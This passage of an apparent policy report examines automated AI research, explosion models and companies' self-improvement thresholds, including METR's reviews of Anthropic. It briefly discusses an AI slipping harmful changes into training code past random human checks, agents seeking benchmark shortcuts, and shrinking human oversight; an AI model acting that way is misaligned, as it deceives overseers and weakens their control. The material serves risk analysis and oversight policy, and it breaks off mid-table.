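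Newer models may do better, and agents have since tried choosing the research question as well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers assessed five papers that agents produced this way. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. One reviewer judged all five papers to be good enough for a workshop, a smaller meeting with a lower bar than the main conference, and the other was stricter. Human experts might disagree with both.

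Agents have some ability to tell a good experiment from a bad one. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments and predicted the results. They predicted better than a simple base rate did, and they ranked the auditors' favorite experiment first more often than chance would explain. Working in teams did not measurably change the quality of their proposals.

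### How these results fit together

Opus 4.8 came close to expert level on TasteVal but failed badly in the shadow evaluations. On TasteVal, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. So although TasteVal's best result came from a better model, Opus 5.5, model quality doesn't fully explain the difference between the two tests.

This is partly because an agent on TasteVal that pursues a bad idea soon gets a low score and can change course. In the shadow evaluations, a poor result could mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that the experiment was too small to tell, and the agents were too quick to conclude that the hypothesis was wrong. Fable 5.1 has a similar weakness in that it tends not to repeat experiments. This does limited damage when each attempt gets a reliable score, but it can ruin a paper whose argument depends entirely on a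 few results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of their tasks without showing the model the score or how it was calculated. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The fall wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. If the effect is real, it is a large loss, but the model would still keep about half its efficiency without the score. The shadow evaluations were harder in other ways too, because the agents had to decide what evidence would settle the question and then convince an expert that the answer was new and true.

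| Experiment | How the AI could tell whether it was doing well | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Grades on a fixed set of tasks | As good as or better than an agent built by people |
| Anthropic's supervision project | Measured performance of the trained model | 97 per cent of the gap closed, against 23 per cent for two researchers |
| TasteVal | A score for each submission | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
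| TasteVal with the score hidden | Tests that the model built for itself | Opus 5.0 was about half as efficient as with the score |
| Shadow evaluations | Reviews by other AI systems | The original authors rejected both papers |

Anthropic's next-step test fits the same pattern. Each decision came from an investigation that a researcher had already chosen to pursue, and the model had to choose only the next step. An agent could choose many good steps in a row and still fail to notice that the whole approach was hopeless.

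AI can still do poorly at research when it has a score to measure its progress. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a test of 45 research tasks that Scale AI published in December 2026. Each task comes with a working baseline, up to 12 hours of chip time and a program for checking progress. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a theoretically perfect score. On tasks about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. The results don't include a human comparison, and a perfect score is impossible on some tasks, so the 29.7 per cent doesn't measure how close AI is to replacing researchers.

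### OpenAI's index and its research intern

OpenAI's RSI Index combines tests based on the company's research, such as debugging, writing kernels and improving another model. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of that family of models, OpenAI reports scores of 57.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. Results vary widely between tests, with Sol scoring 68.3 per cent at finding faults in research code but 9.69 per cent on a test called NanoGPT, where the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5 per cent. Despite its name, the index measures how well a model does tasks that people have defined, not whether one round of improvement makes the next one easier. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the new models reached even its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR (2026) had concluded in June that Sol would not enable fully automated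 AI R&D.

OpenAI also announced that Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave Sol a rather vague instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* quotes a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the settings came from Sol's own training and that Sol's job was to adapt them to Luna and run the training. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol therefore saved a lot of labour, but on a task whose method people had already worked out.

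In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The ratio measures only running time, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

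The intern still needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. This fits the company's definition, which requires human direction. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and would need less human supervision.

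Laboratories other than OpenAI also leave these decisions to people. *rTaste* cites a METR risk assessment of four leading laboratories, which found no sign that agents were deciding what the laboratories should study or how they should spend their money.

### How many loops are fully closed?

Very few published systems improve themselves with no human review. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers describes fully closed loops as "sparse everywhere" but gives no exact count. They are rarest in work on automating research itself, the subject of only 139 of the papers. The most independent kind of system, which also rewrites its own definition of "better", is among the least studied.

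This is partly because researchers tried more independence and it worked badly. Early systems often had a model correct its own answers unaided, but this often failed, so most new systems add an outside check, such as running the code. Chen and colleagues describe the change as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". In a smaller census, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 31 of 45 self-improving systems measured their progress against something a machine could check, such as software tests. The other 14 relied on a more open outcome, such as a reward from their environment.

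Whether a loop counts as closed can depend on which stage one considers. Nobody reviewed AIDE²'s rewrites during the eight-day run, so the run was closed. But people had set the standard beforehand, and they examined the finished agent before drawing conclusions from it. Most laboratories would probably do the same with a far more capable system, since checking the final result takes little time compared with doing the work. A laboratory could also be running a more fully closed loop than any published one.

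### Routine research without exceptional judgement

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that AI could transform research even if it never produces a great idea. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small improvements to existing methods and 200 explore new ones. People would still supply the insights, but AI that can write code and run experiments would give the 800 far more capacity to try variations. It would also give each of the 200 "an army of automated junior researchers" to test ideas that nobody had time for.

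Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making AI systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI takes over that work, people can spend most of their time choosing research directions, and each person can steer far more research.

Ball starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. Ten times as many researchers might raise that to 40 times, but Ball thinks this is unlikely because people may already be finding most of the practical improvements. Automation might only double the yearly gain to eight times, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8 times. If even the increase of a fifth lasted three years, the laboratory's algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been without automation.

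Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past efficiency gains they could explain to two big ideas, which is a reason to expect less from the 800. If that pattern continues, AI may be most valuable for helping the 200 find out sooner which of their ideas work. That would also shift the shortage from labour to chips, since a researcher who can have 50 versions of an idea coded by the evening still needs chips to run them. Ball expects people to keep deciding who gets those chips through office politics, which he thinks will be much harder to automate than coding.

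## What would change if people were no longer needed?

If its research needed no people, a laboratory could expand its research workforce by buying chips or making its AI cheaper to run, instead of by hiring. Projects would no longer wait for someone to read a result and decide what to do next, and human tasks would no longer limit the pace of research. The feedback loop would not be new, and removing people would still not guarantee that research accelerates.

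### A workforce that runs on chips

In their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a working day for a person. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

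The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. If only a tenth of that capacity went to research, and each AI researcher needed ten times as much computing power, the 20 million would fall to 200,000, which is still far more researchers than any laboratory has.

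Suppose this laboratory then finds a way to run the same model with half the computing power. It can run 400,000 AI researchers on the same chips. If those researchers halve the computing power again, it can run 800,000. If a human team made the same discovery, its model would need less computing power, but the team would not grow.

Chan and colleagues write that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. How long it would take an AI workforce depends heavily on which measure of efficiency one uses:

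| What gets cheaper | Yearly gain | Time for the workforce to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, from better algorithms alone (a conservative estimate) | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Running a model, from better algorithms and better chips | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| The price of reaching a given benchmark score, slowest case | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| The price of reaching a given benchmark score, fastest case | 900-fold | 8 months |

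The first two rates come from Genewein and colleagues, and the last two from a study that Chan and colleagues cite. Prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete for customers. A 900-fold fall on one benchmark is also unlikely to apply to research as a whole. The evidence therefore supports "years" better than "months".

Leading laboratories have already grown their staff two- to threefold a year, so a threefold yearly efficiency gain is no faster than their growth through hiring. But hiring can't continue at that rate. A laboratory that started with 2,000 people and tripled its staff every year would need more than 100 million after ten years. An automated workforce could keep growing as long as the efficiency gains continued.

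Some improvements produce better AI researchers instead of more of them. If a laboratory learns to train a more capable model with the same chips, the number of copies it can run may not change. Chan and colleagues treat a gain in quality as equivalent to a proportional gain in numbers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They point out that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may be unable to replace one genius. If so, better models would add more to research than the paper's calculation implies.

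Full automation would also make each new chip more useful. If research effort depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, a laboratory that doubles its chips but not its staff raises research effort by only 41 per cent. If the new chips can also run twice as many AI researchers, the same purchase doubles research effort. This would strengthen the economic loop, in which AI's earnings pay for computing power.

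The work could also go faster because it would not have to wait for people. If an agent finishes an experiment at 6 p.m. on Friday and a person has to choose the next one, the agent may wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Another AI could choose within minutes. Avoiding these delays matters most when the work consists of many short experiments.

### The software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the best-known argument for acceleration after full automation in a March 2025 report for Forethought. They assumed that AI could do all AI research and that the supply of chips stayed fixed, so any acceleration had to come from software (algorithms, data and code). Better software would provide more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

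The outcome depends on whether the return to research, *r*, is above 1. If researchers working in parallel don't get in one another's way, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so if *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work needed for the next doubling.

Full automation could cause an immediate jump in the speed of research, and it could also change whether that speed keeps rising. The table below separates these two effects. In the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, software improvements double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Suppose that full automation immediately cuts the doubling time to one month and that the supply of chips stays fixed.

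| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 3.4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 months |

At the old pace, ten doublings would take 45 months. With an *r* of 0.8, the loop can't sustain acceleration, and by the tenth doubling progress is about as slow as it was before automation. But by then the laboratory has made nearly four years' worth of software progress in about two. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration could therefore still cause a short period of very fast progress, provided the initial jump was large.

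The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of the central estimates described earlier. The wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6, comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a sequel that tries to estimate the size of the effect. They ran simulations that varied the initial jump in speed, how far software could improve before it reached its limits, and *r*. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 per cent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of new chips, although in the simulations all the progress has to come from software.

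The distance to the limits is the weakest of these inputs. To estimate it, the authors asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. When a reader objected that the resulting range was too narrow, one author accepted that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulations allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also make short explosions more likely if it included nearer limits as well as more distant ones. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions normally slow this kind of growth long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research.

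### Answers to the main objections

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider several reasons why full automation might not lead to an explosion. They respond to the concern about diminishing returns by pointing out that most estimates of *r* are above 1. They consider the evidence mixed on a possible shortage of chips for experiments. They also discuss data, tasks that are hard to automate and processes that simply take time.

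The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Chan and colleagues reply that in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own automatically checked attempts. AI research offers some of the same advantage, since an agent can make a change, run it and measure the result. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. The reply works well for the loop inside an AI laboratory, but it gives less reason to expect equally fast progress elsewhere.

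Chan and colleagues answer the objection that some tasks resist automation by citing the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which an explosion can happen despite such tasks if automation advances fast enough. That model includes improvements in both hardware and software, so it is weaker support for an explosion from software alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

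Training is the main process that takes time. A laboratory could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. These replies show that none of the objections is decisive, which is enough to support the paper's claim that an explosion is possible, but not enough to show that one is likely.

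### Would the change be sudden?

People who expect a sudden change think that the last human tasks will hold back most of the gain until AI can do them too. Others expect most of the acceleration to come earlier, while people are still doing some of the research. Much of this disagreement is about how well extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour, which the elasticity of substitution measures.

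Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, and AI gradually learns the remaining tasks. The table shows how much research the laboratory can do compared with what its staff could do alone. The middle column follows Amdahl's law, and the right column uses Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 0.61 |
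|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 6 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 207 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 959 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, automating the last 1 per cent of tasks makes research ten times as productive. In the right-hand column, the same step raises productivity by only about 4 per cent, because the laboratory already uses abundant AI labour in place of scarce human attention. Neither column can describe a real laboratory exactly. Some human tasks, such as approving a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, may be impossible to replace with more of something else, while others, such as choosing which small experiment to run, may be easy to replace by running all the experiments.

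The final step also adds less if AI is already doing a lot. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, a thousandfold increase in labour on a fixed stock of chips would make research about 45 times as fast. If AI already multiplies researchers' labour by ten, as Cotra estimates, only a hundredfold increase remains, and research would become about 13 times as fast as it is now. Nobody has tested the rule on changes anywhere near this large. If experiments need chips in fixed proportion to labour, the gain could be close to zero.

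The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has three stages between assistance and superintelligence. In the first, AI takes over coding until it could replace all of a laboratory's programmers. In the second, its research judgement improves until it could replace the researchers as well. In the third, AI no longer needs people, and progress keeps accelerating only if research judgement improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. AI speeds up research in all three stages, so the acceleration does not begin at any single moment in the model.

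This transition appears to be under way at Anthropic and moving fast. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100 per cent about 15 months later. But the remaining work is probably harder, and the work counted in this share still needs a person to supervise it at a high level.

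These figures also fit the gradual view. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026. Throughout the part of that year for which there are figures, most of the company's work still needed closer human involvement, so a large acceleration seems to have come before full automation. But a doubling is also about the most that Amdahl's law would allow when people still do half the work, so a bigger acceleration could still follow full automation.

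Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AI would bring a single great change to society. If progress keeps accelerating, they think a series of large changes is more likely, as AI enables breakthroughs in one field after another. They expect the feedback loop to have the largest effects if AI can do all of AI research. A transition through a series of large changes could still be very fast, with only months between them.

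### Better at research, or better at everything?

An AI that no longer needed people for AI research might still be a poor lawyer or nurse. The feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while broad capabilities, which matter to most of AI's users, improved at an ordinary pace.

Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well has one extra term. Let *x* be the percentage by which discovery speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Let *s* be the percentage change, for the same rise in efficiency, in how strongly broad capabilities respond to further gains. Algorithms accelerate if *x* is above 1, but broad capabilities accelerate only if

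*x* + *s* > 1.

Suppose that *x* is 1.3 and *s* is −0.5, so each gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the one before. When efficiency has risen tenfold, its yearly percentage growth has doubled, but broad capabilities respond only about a third as strongly to efficiency gains. They are therefore growing 37 per cent more slowly than at the start.

The response could weaken in this way if larger models and better algorithms were enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, while other skills depended on data that laboratories didn't have. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it would mostly affect work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. They expect it to be very uneven, with AI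 solving long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields progress slowly.

Recent achievements already fit this pattern somewhat. Genewein and colleagues list what AI has done with large computing budgets, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A computer can do much of the checking in each case. We would expect to see results like these first if narrow capabilities were improving faster than broad ones, though the results don't show that broad capabilities have stopped improving.

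The gap might also close suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system searching for higher benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery would help models learn skills for which data are scarce, turning narrow progress into broad progress. But if such discoveries require research judgement that is hard to test, a loop that is good at optimising algorithms might run for a long time without making them.

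The distinction also affects how useful a large automated workforce would be. Twenty million AI researchers excellent at speeding up training but poor at recognising new ideas would be much less useful than 20 million copies of a top scientist. Full automation means that AI does all the research a laboratory needs, so a laboratory might meet that definition with a fairly narrow system if it dropped the kinds of research its AI couldn't do.

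### Forecasts of independence and of speed

Forecasts about AI can concern its independence from people or how fast it will improve. METR (2025) asked eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave a probability that AI research could be done without people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) includes a question about how long a task AI can finish by itself.

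| Forecast | Date made | What it predicts | Probability | Independence or speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, experts | August 2025 | Progress three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029 | 20 per cent | Speed |
| METR, superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8 per cent | Speed |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | More than three years of progress in under a year, if AI research has been fully automated | About 60 per cent | Speed, assuming independence |
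| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people, by the end of 2028 | 60 per cent or more | Independence |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | 80 per cent success on software tasks that take a person eight hours, by 2030 | 50 per cent | Task autonomy |
| OpenAI | Stated in 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None given, as this is a goal | Independence |

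METR asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a laboratory uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If it grew tenfold a year over the six years, the same growth in two years would be a millionfold increase. METR didn't specify whether people would still be doing research, so growth achieved by human researchers with very good AI assistants would count.

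METR then asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain abilities. Asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median estimate from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' median rose only from 20 to 20.5 per cent. Supposing that AI did better than people on day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR calls the results only suggestive, since the sample was very small and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

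METR's later estimate for Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it covers one company and a different starting period. The two years would also have to begin by January 2027, and the pace would have to average three times the old one.

Clark forecasts "no-human-involved AI R&D". He didn't expect it in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish, at first with models well behind the best. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance for 2027 at 30 per cent. His evidence is mostly about engineering. In one test, for example, AI systems had to adapt small language models to do well on particular benchmarks. The best scored between 25 and 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions that people had trained. Clark considered the AI systems' results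 already quite meaningful.

Clark was less certain that AI could replace researchers' creativity, but he doubted that it would need to. He thinks most progress comes from routine engineering, so an AI without original ideas could still improve itself, "albeit at a slower rate" than one that had them. By this reasoning, AI research could stop needing people without getting faster. Clark told Axios he expects that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but he gave no probability for that.

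According to ForkLog, Clark also said that if he is wrong and fully automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he will take this as a sign that the current approach to AI is missing something that people will have to invent. That outcome would be weak evidence about how much research had sped up, because it could have accelerated a great deal by then with people still directing it.

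The 2026 survey shows why forecasts about single tasks are a poor guide to either question. Its superforecasters expected AI to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than its experts did. In METR's pilot, a different group of superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts that progress would speed up. Someone can expect AI to finish a day's programming reliably within two years and still doubt, without contradiction, that this will triple the pace of research. Chan and colleagues extend a recent trend and predict that by mid-2028, only a few months after OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher, AI will be able to do research projects that last several months. An AI that could do such projects might still need someone to decide which ones were worth doing.

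## Should warning thresholds track speed or independence?

Several AI companies have published thresholds at which they would treat their models' ability to do AI research as a serious risk. Some thresholds depend on how fast AI is improving, others on whether it can do the research without people. Fast progress and independent research cause different problems, and a laboratory can have one without the other.

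### Too little time or too little oversight

In its November 2026 primer, AISI warns that faster progress could outpace developers' ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also notes that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next.

A laboratory's staff could choose every experiment and check every result even as AI tools cut the time between models from 20 weeks to four. If a full set of safety tests took six weeks, the next model would be ready before the results for the last one arrived. The staff might understand their models as well as before, but they would have less time to act on what they found. Governments and other companies would also have less time to prepare, for instance by fixing security flaws before a model that could exploit them became widely available.

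A laboratory that replaces its researchers with AI to save money might still take 20 weeks over each model. It would have plenty of time for tests, but few people who know why its training methods work. If the model that grades answers favours confident ones, its successor may pick up the same preference and pass it on when it grades the model after that. People who see only the final scores might never notice, especially if AI also wrote the tests.

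The amount of human checking matters at any speed. Suppose an AI slips ten harmful changes into the training code. If people check a random half of all changes and recognise every harmful one they see, they will almost certainly catch at least one of the ten. If they check only 2 per cent, the chance of catching at least one falls to 18 per cent, even if the project takes years.

Anthropic's past year is an example of research speeding up without AI working independently, if METR is right that progress roughly doubled while people directed the work. OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to run the later training of Luna is a small example of the reverse, because Sol adapted the settings that shaped Luna but hardly changed the pace of progress.

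### What the companies' thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for automated AI R&D that the company can cross through either independence or speed. It crosses the threshold through independence if its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It crosses through speed if it sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed significantly to research. For speed, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

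A doubled rate means two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

The July revision also settled how to treat AI that only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose a laboratory's models improved by 14 points this year, the same as last year, but would have improved by only 7 without AI's help because ideas are getting harder to find. AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, reasoning that the forces slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's help and keep progress steady. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. But this laboratory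 would depend heavily on AI, and its threshold would give no warning of that until AI could replace the entire research staff.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This level measures how much a model helps researchers, and a model could reach it without speeding up overall progress much or doing any research alone. The company's "automated research intern" might not reach this level, since an intern usually contributes less than a mid-career engineer.

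OpenAI calls the upper level "Critical" and describes it as fully automated AI R&D. It looks for either of two signs. The early sign is a superhuman AI research scientist. The late sign is a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. The late sign measures only speed, so a laboratory that still depended on its staff could show it. Neither sign would appear if an AI that was only as good as OpenAI's researchers replaced all of them without making progress five times as fast, even though research would then be fully automated in the ordinary sense.

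OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework doesn't define "superhuman". The objection seems fair because AI already outperforms experts at choosing experiments in some tests but does much worse on research without a score.

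Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets separate thresholds for speed and independence. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" if its use has substantially sped up AI progress from historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

Google recommends stricter security for models that can automate AI research than for models that only accelerate it, because a thief would gain more from them. It expects acceleration to come from models working within a company's systems and procedures, so a thief who stole only the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) would get only part of the benefit. A model that could do the research by itself would let anyone with its weights and enough computing power build much more capable AI in a short time.

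| Threshold | What it depends on | What should happen then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Either speed (a doubling) or independence | Developers should make a strong case that security, oversight and the models' own behaviour keep the risk low |
| OpenAI, High | The value of AI assistance | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either speed (fivefold) or a superhuman AI researcher | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
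| Google, acceleration level 1 | Speed (no figure given) | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Independence | Security level 4, and the same kind of safety case |

The companies' speed thresholds differ widely. If AI had made progress at each company 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's main estimate for Anthropic, Google could reasonably call that a substantial acceleration. Anthropic would be almost exactly at its threshold, and OpenAI would be far below its Critical threshold. The comparison is only approximate because the companies measure from different starting points.

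The consequences of crossing a threshold differ just as much. OpenAI sets the highest threshold and promises the strongest response. Anthropic's threshold is lower, but in its policy the company recommends the full set of precautions for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the threshold and can't yet argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Without such a lead, Anthropic isn't obliged to stop just because a model crosses the threshold.

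### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. This is a serious gap in Anthropic's argument because its policy sets the threshold for fields, including weapons, energy and AI itself, in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Even if AI can't replace researchers, it might still make progress in those fields much faster.

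METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in the key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

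By August the dispute was about whether Anthropic had reached the speed threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the revised threshold and covered a more powerful unreleased model called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded that the pace of progress had not yet doubled but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not broadly slowing its development work.

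*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

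METR and Anthropic largely agree on the size of the acceleration but disagree about how to report an uncertain estimate so close to the threshold of 2. METR's margin of error extended well to either side of 2, so nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached it. Parts of the threshold's wording also support METR's position. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling, and a company at 1.9 whose AI is still improving has some reason to expect one. Automation has to be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling, but it does not have to produce all of it. The figure to compare with 2 is therefore METR's 1.9 for all causes together, not the lower figure for AI's contribution alone.

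The choice of baseline could matter more than either point. The threshold's baseline is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. METR's earlier period ran until October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. METR's figure for the speed-up since then is too low if AI was helping, and too high if Anthropic had a faster stretch before that period.

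It is more reasonable to act on a threshold that has been "plausibly crossed" when it is an early warning than when it is a final limit, because a company that waits until it is sure will get the warning late. Google allows for this by setting "alert thresholds" a little below its main levels, so that a model doesn't pass a main level unnoticed between assessments. Anthropic also says it might make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding precautions.

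The one definite effect of a ruling that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would have been a mandatory outside review. The company's policy requires one when a model has crossed the threshold and the public risk report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. METR reviewed the August report anyway, so the ruling would have made little practical difference this time. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and outsiders can't check that decision because of the company's redactions.

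OpenAI's critics raise a similar concern. The forum post points out that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organisation had evaluated.

The case also shows why a threshold based only on independence would be inadequate. A threshold triggered only when AI replaced the research staff would have given no warning, even though the pace of progress may already have doubled.

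### Which measurements reveal which problem?

Companies need different evidence for speed than for human involvement. The table sorts measurements that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, one that Toner and colleagues suggest, and two that METR and Anthropic already use.

| Indicator | Source | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in capability scores | METR | Speed |
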